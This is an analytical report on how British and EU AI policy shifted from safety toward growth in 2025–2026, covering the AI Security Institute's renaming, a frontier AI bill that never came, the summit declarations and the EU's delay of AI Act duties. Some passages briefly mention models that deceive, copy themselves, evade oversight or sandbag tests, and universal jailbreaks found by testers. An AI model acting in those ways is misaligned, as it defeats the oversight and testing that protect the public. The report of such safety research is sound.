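| May 2026 | Amnesty International | 9 organisations | Reject the agreed text |

The signatories repeatedly complained that nobody had shown that such a new law needed changing. Draghi had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence.

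### What the critics wanted instead

The critics agreed that the Paris summit had gone badly but on little else, including whether countries should have signed its declaration. Mowshowitz thought the UK was right to refuse a text that ignored catastrophic risks, whereas Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, criticised the refusal in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Davies (2025) reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said countries had not signed because the declaration was weak. His account fits the official British explanation much better than the American one.

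Amodei wanted governments to make developers disclose their safety plans, and to help outside experts measure whether models could assist with cyberattacks or weapons. FLI went further: it wanted national institutes to audit companies against clear standards, and governments to agree on "red lines" for self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, deception, cyberattacks and help with weapons.

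The European rights groups wanted the EU to keep and enforce the AI Act. They mainly feared surveillance, and biased or secret systems deciding who gets a job or a welfare payment. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told Davies that the summit had also neglected inequality, including poorer countries' lack of access to computing power.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the British institute's new name for a different reason. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the change to "security" and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that Britain was preparing to use frontier AI in defence. She warned that attackers could exploit these models or extract sensitive data from them, and that superficial tests "under the banner of security" might get the models approved too early. She did not mention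 surveillance or discrimination, though critics often link the new name to neglect of discrimination. She called for independent testing, insulated from partnerships with industry.

This puts her at odds with Amodei, who wanted democracies to lead in AI and to make "judicious use" of it in their defence. His company also signed an agreement with AISI when it was renamed, the kind of partnership she distrusted. FLI wanted closer talks with China about safety, while Amodei put more weight on keeping authoritarian states from gaining a military lead.

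A government could therefore satisfy one group and do nothing for another. For example, mandatory tests for biological risks would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program.

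## The case that words changed more than rules

A sceptical reading of the growth turn is that ministers changed their vocabulary in early 2025 to please Washington and investors, but left most AI law and most safety work as they were. If that is right, the turn's defenders and critics, who agree that something important happened, have mostly been arguing about speeches.

Ministers had a reason to avoid the word "safety" even if they still believed in the work. Some American Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). A British or Canadian official who wanted to keep testing whether models could help someone make a pathogen could avoid that quarrel by calling the work "security". Investors wanted to hear about growth, and on 14 February 2025 *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand*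 (Coulter, 2025) reported a minister's claim that even the renamed institute would help "grow the economy".

A change of label need not be dishonest. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends that advocates look for safety policies that really do serve other goals too (*Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*). Her examples include government testing of AI capabilities, which can reveal useful applications as well as threats.

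Much of what governments did in 2025 fits this reading. The allies had more AI law in force in early 2026 than when Vance spoke in Paris, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The UK Government's growth plan, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), listed leadership on AI safety among the country's strengths. It also recommended that the government continue to support and grow AISI, according to a summary by BCS, the British computing society, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The AI Security Institute still lists research on whether AI systems behave as intended, how people can control them if they do not, and whether the systems can copy themselves. Kraus also cites a British agreement with Canada's institute, joint testing by several institutes, and a first AI dialogue between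 the UK and China.

But the EU and South Korea had passed their laws before the turn began. Those laws took effect on time because nobody had stopped them, and in July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems. The claim that words changed more than rules therefore fits 2025 better than 2026. Kraus was unconvinced by it even in August 2025. He acknowledged that one might call the British renaming a "surface-level brand makeover", but thought that efforts to reduce risk were becoming the exception.

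### What a reassurance can hide

The opposite suspicion is that governments used reassuring language to hide real losses. The American institute shows how little an early assurance can be worth. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release under which the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities and a name that included "safety". The administration then named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Kraus, it also gave the centre the new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre may well have continued testing with the allies, but it now also had the job of resisting their rules.

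In Britain, people suspected that the institute had dropped its work on bias. According to eWeek, its founding remit in 2023 ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, but in February 2025 the government said it would not focus on bias. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told Parliament that the team had "always focused on" its current priorities and that his department dealt with discrimination elsewhere. One critic, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, was "deeply concerned" and could not tell whether anyone still planned to do the work. Finding out who was right would require checking how staff and funding were allocated.

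### A test of substance

It is more useful to look for changes that a company, a tester or a person harmed by AI would notice. Five questions cover most of them:

1. Did a binding duty disappear or shrink?
2. Did the date on which it applies move?
3. Did penalties or investigations become weaker?
4. Did the government's safety body lose money, staff or access to models?
5. Did the government drop a law it had promised?

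If ministers changed only their words, the answer to each of the first four questions should be "no" almost everywhere. The baseline is what each government had passed, funded or promised by the end of 2024, and any new duties since then count in that government's favour. Each question needs separate answers for frontier AI and other AI.

A delay is harder to judge than a repeal. The duty remains in law, but it does not protect anyone whom a hiring program unfairly rejects in the meantime, and the government can delay it again. Grace periods raise a similar problem. Some laws begin with one, during which the duties apply but the authorities hold back fines and sometimes investigations. A company then loses little by waiting to comply, though careful companies will comply anyway.

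Outsiders can usually find out the safety bodies' budgets and staff numbers, but it is much harder to learn what access they have to models. For a body like AISI, access matters more than budget or staffing because it depends on developers' consent. An institute could keep every employee and still get new models too late to test them properly.

The last question is the hardest to score because it concerns laws that were never passed, so there is no repeal to record. Britain's promised bill had no published text, so nobody could work out what the public might lose. Canada's AIDA had a text, but a parliament can rewrite a bill or let it die for reasons unrelated to AI. Governments also seldom announce that they have given up on a law. They say it will come later, and people eventually stop asking. The EU's AI Liability Directive is easier to score because the Commission had published the proposal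 and withdrew it in 2025.

A promised law can also do some good before it passes, if companies behave better in the hope of preventing it. Dropping the promise is therefore a loss, but a smaller and less certain one than repealing an existing legal duty. The size of the loss depends on how detailed the proposal was and how close it had come to passing.

### The four summit texts

The change in words is easier to measure. Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU signed the main text at all four AI summits, and the UK signed all but the one in Paris.

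India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, the first in the series held in the Global South. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, credited the summit with a "$200 billion boost". The summit's declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras", including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. Only the pillar on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes close to discussing danger.

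The table uses copies published by the UK government, the Australian government, the Prime Minister of Canada and the Embassy of India in Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). The last column is a hand count that excludes titles and headings.

| Text | Dangers named | What the signatories undertook | Who signed | "Safe" or "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental; cyber and biological dangers; loss of control; disinformation; bias | To study the risks together, develop risk-based policies at home and keep meeting | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | 15 |
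| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | None specifically, only "risks" in general | To support safety institutes and cooperation between them | 10 countries and the EU, without China | 12 |
| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; models that deceive people, copy themselves or evade oversight | To identify thresholds of severe risk, with the aim of having proposals before the Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU, without China | About 25 |
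| Paris, February 2025 | Risks to information integrity | To start work on public-interest AI, energy and jobs | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and UK | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | To keep cooperating, with voluntary platforms, principles and playbooks | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February, including the US, UK and China | 0 |

The number of New Delhi signatories comes from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Other counts are slightly lower because some countries joined late.

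The verbs became weaker too. At Bletchley the signatories wrote four times that they "resolve" to do something. In New Delhi they wrote six times that they "take note" of something, which in diplomatic language commits a government to very little, and used "voluntary" ten times. One sentence seems to have been kept but weakened. The Bletchley signatories called deepening their understanding of the potential risks "especially urgent". In New Delhi they agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

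The weaker text attracted more governments. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told Dawn that the American endorsement, after the refusal in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) drew a milder conclusion, that Washington may support cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding. The allies do not seem to have won stronger wording late in the negotiations. A draft of 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version and already omits the words "safety" and "risk".

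None of this repealed any rules. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the lack of specific commitments on enforceable safety standards, but notes that the earlier summits were not meant to produce binding ones either. The clearest loss is the Seoul summit's plan to define thresholds of severe risk, which the New Delhi signatories also did not take up.

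### The limits of counting words

The result depends heavily on which document one counts. Jennings-Trace's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* repeated a claim that the British government's January 2025 plan, with its AI "Growth Zones", never mentions "safety" or "harm". That cannot be true of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which proposed those zones and praises the AI Safety Institute by name.

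Word counts can also mislead. The leaders' declaration from Seoul is roughly half as long as the Bletchley text, so "safe" and "safety" make up a larger share of its words, yet the leaders named no particular danger. One of the ministers' about 25 uses of these words is in the phrase "social safety nets". A government that replaces "safety" with "security" lowers the count even if its staff keep running the same tests.

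A summit text also depends on who hosts and who attends. India wanted to talk about development, and a text that Russia, Iran and the United States can all sign is unlikely to be bold. It is fairer to compare texts from the same group. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the UK, Japan and Canada, produced a code of conduct for AI developers that covered biological threats and self-replicating models. Kraus found that G7 leaders did not use the word "safety" in their 2025 Statement on AI for Prosperity. They worried mainly about power grids and people missing out on the technology.

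The host and the guest list therefore cannot explain the whole change, although the US had a new government by 2025. Kraus also describes the G7 texts from 2016 to 2018 as mostly optimistic, so the cautious language of 2023 and 2024 may have been the exception.

### When words have effects of their own

A change of language can matter even when the law stays the same, because officials and companies use it to judge what will happen next. An official who hears ministers talk only about opportunity is less likely to spend months on a proposal for new duties. Whittlestone advises people to draft rules that are not "politically tractable" today and keep them ready for a moment of greater concern. Kraus suggests that leaders who want to ease tensions with Washington may hesitate to push AI policies it dislikes. Both effects are plausible but hard to check, since a proposal that was never written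 leaves no public trace.

Ministers' speeches can affect whether companies prepare for a duty, even before the rules change. In a hypothetical case, preparing costs a company €200,000, and failing to prepare costs it €300,000 if the duty applies on time. If managers think there is a 90% chance that it will, the expected cost of waiting is €270,000, so they prepare. If speeches lower their estimate to 50%, the expected cost of waiting falls to €150,000, so they wait. Once enough companies have waited, they can truthfully tell the government that industry is not ready, which gives it a reason to delay the duty. In the EU, missing technical standards also gave companies a reason to wait, so it is hard to say how much the speeches added.

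Investment and industrial policy can make the new priorities harder to abandon. Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, argues that chips, data centres and domestic models now drive policy more than safety does, and that the change is proving difficult to reverse although civil society, regulators and even some governments want more restraint. The next two summits, which Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates will host, seem unlikely to reverse it. Bologa, in *AI Summitry*, expects countries that can offer computing power, training and financing to shape the agenda.

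Words probably matter most where cooperation is voluntary. A developer legally required to submit a model must do so whatever ministers say, but one that submits voluntarily may wonder whether the government still cares. Britain's new vocabulary could have discouraged cooperation for this reason, or encouraged it, since American companies may have found it easier to open their models to a security institute than to a safety institute.

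## The United Kingdom: a renamed institute and a bill that did not come

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025. It also gradually abandoned a promised law on the most powerful models, which was a larger change, though no minister had admitted to abandoning the law by summer 2026.

### The promise of July 2024

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech of 17 July, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls this wording somewhat more tentative.

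Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, gave some details of the bill in a written statement on 26 July 2024. It would apply to the small number of companies developing the most powerful models and create no new rules for anyone who only used AI. It would also put AISI on a "statutory footing", giving the institute a permanent remit in law. Kyle promised a consultation "shortly" and argued that the law would help growth by ending uncertainty for developers and strengthening public trust.

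Kyle used the same statement to commission a growth plan from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur. In July 2024, more than three months before the US election, ministers evidently saw no conflict between promoting AI and regulating the companies developing the most advanced models.

AISI's leaders wanted the law. In *Our First Year*, their November 2024 review, Ilott and Leung called the statutory footing a "critical step" towards the power and independence the institute would need.

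### The Action Plan kept the promise

The government published Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025 and accepted nearly all of its 50 recommendations. In its response, published the same day, it promised to expand publicly controlled computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, create "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get easier access to power and planning approval, and set up a new unit to back British companies at the frontier. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote that the plan would make Britain an "AI superpower". According to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), the government itself pointed out that the plan focused more on productivity and growth than on safety.

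Britain adopted its growth strategy without dropping its plan for a frontier bill with binding rules. One week before Donald Trump returned to the White House, ministers accepted Clifford's recommendation to keep supporting AISI. They added that they would consult on legislation covering the "critical risks" of the next generation of models and intended to make AISI a statutory body, and they gave spring 2025 as the date.

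### What Kyle changed in Munich

Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a criminal misuse team, which AISI would set up with the Home Office. The team would study, among other things, how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is part of the Ministry of Defence.

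The government announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day. Its new Sovereign AI unit, rather than AISI, had negotiated the deal, which was mainly about using AI in public services and scientific research. Ministers said they wanted more such agreements with leading AI companies. The government was now seeking growth partnerships with the same developers whose models AISI tested, which lends some support to the worry that the institute might go easy on them. But such agreements may also have helped AISI, since its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute.

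AISI's remit narrowed, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the press release. Yet Kyle said in the same document that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the new name better described AISI's focus and matched what the public expected of it. He also said that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and he cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from their misuse.

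That last point is important because the government's press release had named only things people might do with AI, such as making weapons or committing fraud. Someone who read only the press release could easily have concluded that the government had dropped loss of control from the remit as well as bias. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described an even narrower remit, reporting that AISI would now be dedicated to countering AI cyber threats. That overlooks even the chemical and biological weapons named in the press release.

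In the letter Kyle also named his department's other work on bias: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for discrimination, and work on AI "assurance", meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely. Both may be useful, but neither is a state laboratory that tests the newest models for bias before their public release.

It is unclear whether AISI had been doing much work on bias. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung listed five subjects for its tests: cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards, and effects on society. They did not mention bias, which had been in the institute's founding remit a year earlier, though it might fall under effects on society. Kyle therefore probably ruled out more future work than existing work.

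### Did the work change?

The figures below allow a rough comparison. Those for the period before the renaming come from Ilott and Leung. The later ones come from the AI Security Institute's *About* page and list of announcements, from Beaumont, and from AI minister Kanishka Narayan's answers to questions in the Commons on 20 May 2026.

| | By November 2024 | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | No figure given | £66 million a year |
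| Technical staff | No figure given | More than 100 |
| Models tested | 16 | More than 30 in total by December 2025 |
| Published results | Some lessons from the first year, plus dozens of tests for others to use | First public report on trends across two years of testing |
| Alignment research funding | No figure given | £27 million, including partners' money, with 60 projects funded by February 2026 |
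| Access before release | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies working with AISI | All the frontier companies, according to Narayan |

Some figures are missing, so it is unclear how much the budget and staff grew. Beaumont wrote that the team was growing in 2025, and there is no sign of a cut.

He also wrote that AISI had tested more models than ever. That is true of the total, but the pace seems to have held roughly steady, with 16 models in the first year and at least 15 in the next thirteen months or so. These counts don't measure how thorough the tests were, though, and AISI added several difficult tests in 2025. It built a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself, and tried ways to detect "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it could. Working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks, it found dozens of weaknesses, including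 new "universal jailbreaks", each of which can get round a model's safeguards on many different requests.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), published in December 2025, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. AISI had previously released only some of its results because many were sensitive, so the report gave the public a better view of them. Developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

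AISI's research also went beyond crime and national security. It published a study in *Science* on AI persuasion, with over 76,000 participants. In late 2025 it started a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers AI's effects on the economy and on people's emotional lives, and whether humans can catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning. In March 2026 Narayan confirmed in a written answer that AISI was researching loss of control.

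The government's language about research grants could differ greatly from the work they funded. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million AISI programme with grants of up to £200,000 for research on problems such as AI misuse and the failure of critical systems. Feryal Clark, then a minister, introduced the programme by talking about economic growth and jobs.

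Kyle's claim holds up for frontier risks, where the work continued and in several areas expanded. It doesn't hold up for bias, at least formally, and Beaumont himself described a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit". Most of this evidence comes from AISI or ministers, who have an interest in a flattering account, and outsiders can't check the tests that AISI keeps secret.

### How the bill slipped away

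The spring 2025 date for the consultation passed, and ministers became less specific. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators, and did not mention the promise. When a peer asked in October about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied by describing the institute's research. On 17 November a minister told the House of Lords that she could not confirm the timing of any bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025).

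When asked about the most powerful models, ministers answered that most AI systems should be regulated at the "point of use". This means that a bank's regulator should deal with AI in banks and a medical regulator with AI in hospitals. Kyle had already accepted that in July 2024, when he excluded users of AI from the bill and confined it to a few developers. The ministers' answer was therefore not a policy on frontier AI.

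Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that growth was her "No. 1 priority" and that her priorities were "completely in alignment" with Kyle's (*Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). In a written answer early in 2026, the government still declined to speculate about future legislation but said it would "not hesitate to act" if the evidence called for it.

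The next King's Speech came on 13 May 2026. Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, counted 37 bills, eight carried over from the previous session. None was an AI bill. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, noted in *King's Speech 2026* (2026) that AI appeared only at the margins of other proposals. The main example is the Regulating for Growth Bill. Ministers wanted to use it to create "sandboxes" across the economy, where businesses could try out new products, including AI, in real settings under controlled conditions. They also proposed to strengthen regulators' duty to promote growth.

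A week later a Liberal Democrat MP asked Narayan where the AI bill was. He replied that the government had delivered 75% of the Action Plan.

### Why it slipped

Ministers never published a reason for the delay, so the explanations in circulation rest on weaker evidence than the delay itself.

The best-known explanation for the bill's delay is that ministers wanted to please the Trump administration. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, from March 2025, traces this to anonymous Labour sources, who had told the Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer for that reason. The timing fits, since the government had repeated its promise of a bill in January and stopped giving dates soon after Trump took office. But timing alone can't establish the motive, and no minister confirmed it.

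In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers now planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and that they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The copyright dispute is well documented, because the government was already consulting on when developers may train models on other people's work. But ministers could have gone ahead with a narrow bill on frontier models without settling that dispute, so copyright explains the delay only if they had first chosen to combine the two issues.

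The public record shows that ministers badly wanted investment, but not that they delayed the bill to get it. In July 2024 Kyle had argued that a targeted law would reassure developers. His department never explained whether its view had changed, or why.

### Britain on the five questions

Three of the five questions hardly apply to frontier AI, because Britain had no binding duties on the developers of these models to shrink, postpone or stop enforcing. AISI did not visibly lose money, staff or access. But the government in effect dropped a law promised in the manifesto, without saying so. Ministers never published a draft, but they had been quite specific about whom the law would cover.

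For other AI, British law became slightly stricter. Kendall told the science committee in December 2025 that some AI chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, and that she would legislate if necessary. By May 2026, according to Narayan, the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to apply rules on illegal content to unregulated chatbots. Parliament was also considering a cybersecurity bill that would regulate data centres. The sandboxes and the stronger growth duty may later make regulators more lenient, but in May 2026 they were only proposals.

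Ministers were therefore willing to pass AI rules for harms they could show were already happening, particularly to children, but not for the dangers that Britain had put on the international agenda at Bletchley.

### Knowledge without power

Britain arguably kept its technical capacity but gave up legal power, and the events of June 2026 largely support this view. AISI had tested two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before release. In a Lords debate on 16 June, a peer said that the institute had found ways round the models' safeguards, including some that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. He asked for a legal power to delay or block such launches. The minister did not dispute his account. She said that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had advised companies on how to protect themselves,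 and that sector regulators were best placed to deal with the risks. By then the US government had used its legal powers to have both models withdrawn.

But Britain never had the power to stop a release, so it gave up only the prospect of that power. Kyle had promised "requirements" on developers and a permanent remit for AISI, but he had never said that the institute would be able to do this. Even the promised bill might therefore have left Anthropic free to go ahead with a release.

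AISI's findings can also have some legal force indirectly. Narayan told a committee of the UK Parliament that the institute often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which can act under the laws it enforces. This helps with illegal content on a chatbot, but much less with a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because no sector regulator is obviously responsible for that risk.

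The more serious difficulty is that technical capacity and legal power are hard to separate, because AISI's access depends on developers' consent. A company can withdraw that consent when a test matters most. Ilott and Leung had asked for a statutory footing partly to secure the institute's independence. Defenders of the voluntary system can fairly say that it has worked better than its critics expected in 2024, when several companies had yet to give access, and that developers might share less with a body that could block their products.

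Testing may also become more expensive. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Even without cuts, a budget of £66 million a year may then pay for fewer informative tests.

Some critics of the voluntary approach wanted a broader law than the one Labour had promised. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, told the Lords on 4 June 2026 that Britain needed a bill covering AI in every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Kyle had ruled out a bill that broad. Like the European rights groups, Holmes argued that regulation would bring both trust and growth.

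Kendall gave a fair idea of the government's priorities on 8 July 2026, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Asked for her most significant achievements, she named support for British AI companies, including a £500 million investment fund and a £1.1 billion hardware plan. She also named a ban on social media for under-16s and her work for women in science. She did not mention AISI or a frontier AI law.

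Without that law, ministers can change AISI's remit by press release, as Kyle did in Munich. The institute's place in government is also insecure. Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, planned to abolish the department AISI belongs to.

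## The European Union: from calls for a pause to a delay in law

Unlike Britain, which had no frontier law to postpone, the EU had the AI Act, with a published start date for each part. In July 2025 the European Commission publicly refused to delay those dates. In November it proposed delaying the Act's most demanding parts. On 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start, the AI Omnibus postponed them until December 2027.

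### The liability directive goes first

On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission adopted its work programme for the year, which listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals it meant to withdraw. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm done by AI. A claimant normally has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is hard when the evidence is in the company's software. The directive would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault caused the damage unless the company showed otherwise.

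The Commission said it made the decision because it foresaw no agreement on the text. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, objected, but the Commission formally withdrew it that October. Vance's speech is very unlikely to have caused the initial decision, since the Commission made it the same day.

A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers injury, property damage and data loss, so it offers little to someone unfairly rejected by hiring software.

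### The calls for a pause

The argument for pausing the AI Act itself was mostly about technical standards. The Act describes the high-risk duties in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these phrases into detailed specifications, called harmonised standards. Authorities presume a company complies if it follows these standards. Without them, a company can still comply, but it has to interpret the law itself and hope the authority agrees. The Commission had asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline.

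In early June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready. Later that month the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules confusing and asked for a pause. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They wanted it to also cover the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to start within a month.

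The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause. The rights groups that wrote to the Commission on 9 July were defending a timetable it had just reaffirmed.

The refusal to pause the rules held for general-purpose models, and the obligations covering them began on 2 August 2025 as planned. For high-risk systems, it lasted four and a half months, until the European Commission proposed a delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The proposal lists the consultations behind it. Officials had been asking companies about problems with the EU's digital rules since April, and they discussed simplification with member states in June and September. Simplifying a law does not have to mean delaying it, but the Commission was already collecting the complaints it would later cite.

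In September, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November, France and Germany backed a 12-month delay. The Commission published its proposal the next day.

### Dates tied to standards

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start only after the necessary standards, or other support such as official guidelines, were available. Once the Commission confirmed this by a formal decision, the duties would apply after six months for Annex III systems, such as hiring software, and after 12 months for AI in Annex I products. If no decision came, they would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

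If the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that the standards for hiring software were ready, the duties would have applied from 1 June 2027, ten months after the original date but six months before the final deadline. The arrangement fitted the stated problem well, because the delay would have ended soon after the standards were ready.

Its weakness was that no company could know when the Commission would decide. A firm might have waited a year for the decision and then had six months to prepare. PubAffairs Bruxelles reported in *Artificial Intelligence Act* that members of the European Parliament introduced fixed dates to provide predictability and legal certainty. The Council, which represents the member states, also wanted fixed dates, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

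The dates they chose were the final deadlines in the Commission's proposal. Companies now knew when the duties would start, but the public could no longer benefit from an earlier start.

The European Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the Act might save between €297 million and €433 million. Even the higher figure is less than one euro for each of the EU's 440 million consumers. The Commission did no impact assessment, saying that the changes were "technical in nature" and that there were no options worth comparing. That is hard to accept, because it could have compared a shorter delay, a delay for small firms only, or a period in which the duties applied but authorities imposed no fines.

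### From proposal to law

The Commission had proposed the AI Omnibus as part of a larger package that would also amend the GDPR and other digital laws. Legislators separated it from the rest so that it could take effect before 2 August 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The other changes were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus became law.

The Council had agreed its position by 19 March 2026 (SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, 2026), and Parliament adopted its own a week later. Negotiators had hoped to finish in April, but they disagreed over the products in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal early on 7 May, under the Cypriot presidency of the Council, and the member states' ambassadors approved it on 13 May (Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional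 agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026).

Parliament voted four times. The committee figures come from Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* and *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament's figures come from two of its press releases, *Artificial Intelligence Act* and *AI Act*.

| Date in 2026 | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
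|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Committees, on Parliament's position | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| 26 March | Full Parliament, on its position | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 2 June | Committees, on the deal | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June | Full Parliament, on the deal | 423 | 57 | 174 |

Support in the full Parliament fell from 89% to 65% of those taking part. The nationalist Patriots for Europe group had moved to reject the deal, and the conservative ECR group had proposed amendments, including to the article on the Act's scope (Agence Europe, *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*). French members of the liberal and Socialist groups largely abstained, and the French Socialists voted against the text in one decisive vote, according to Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus: A Vote Less Consensus-Driven Than It Seems* (2026). Because the dissenters came from the right, the centre and the left, the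 drop in support is poor evidence that members had become more worried about safety.

The deadline also gave even MEPs who disliked parts of the text a reason to accept it. If negotiators had failed to agree by 2 August, the high-risk duties would have applied without the standards. The Council adopted the law on 29 June. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

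### What moved and what stayed

The table follows the text of the law (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and the law firm Cooley's comparison of dates (2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Start date before | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III (hiring, credit, policing and others) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I (AI in regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
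| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Deadline for each member state to open a regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Other transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
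| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The legislators also eased several duties. Employers and AI providers no longer have to "ensure" that their staff understand AI well enough, but must take measures to help them learn. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger someone.

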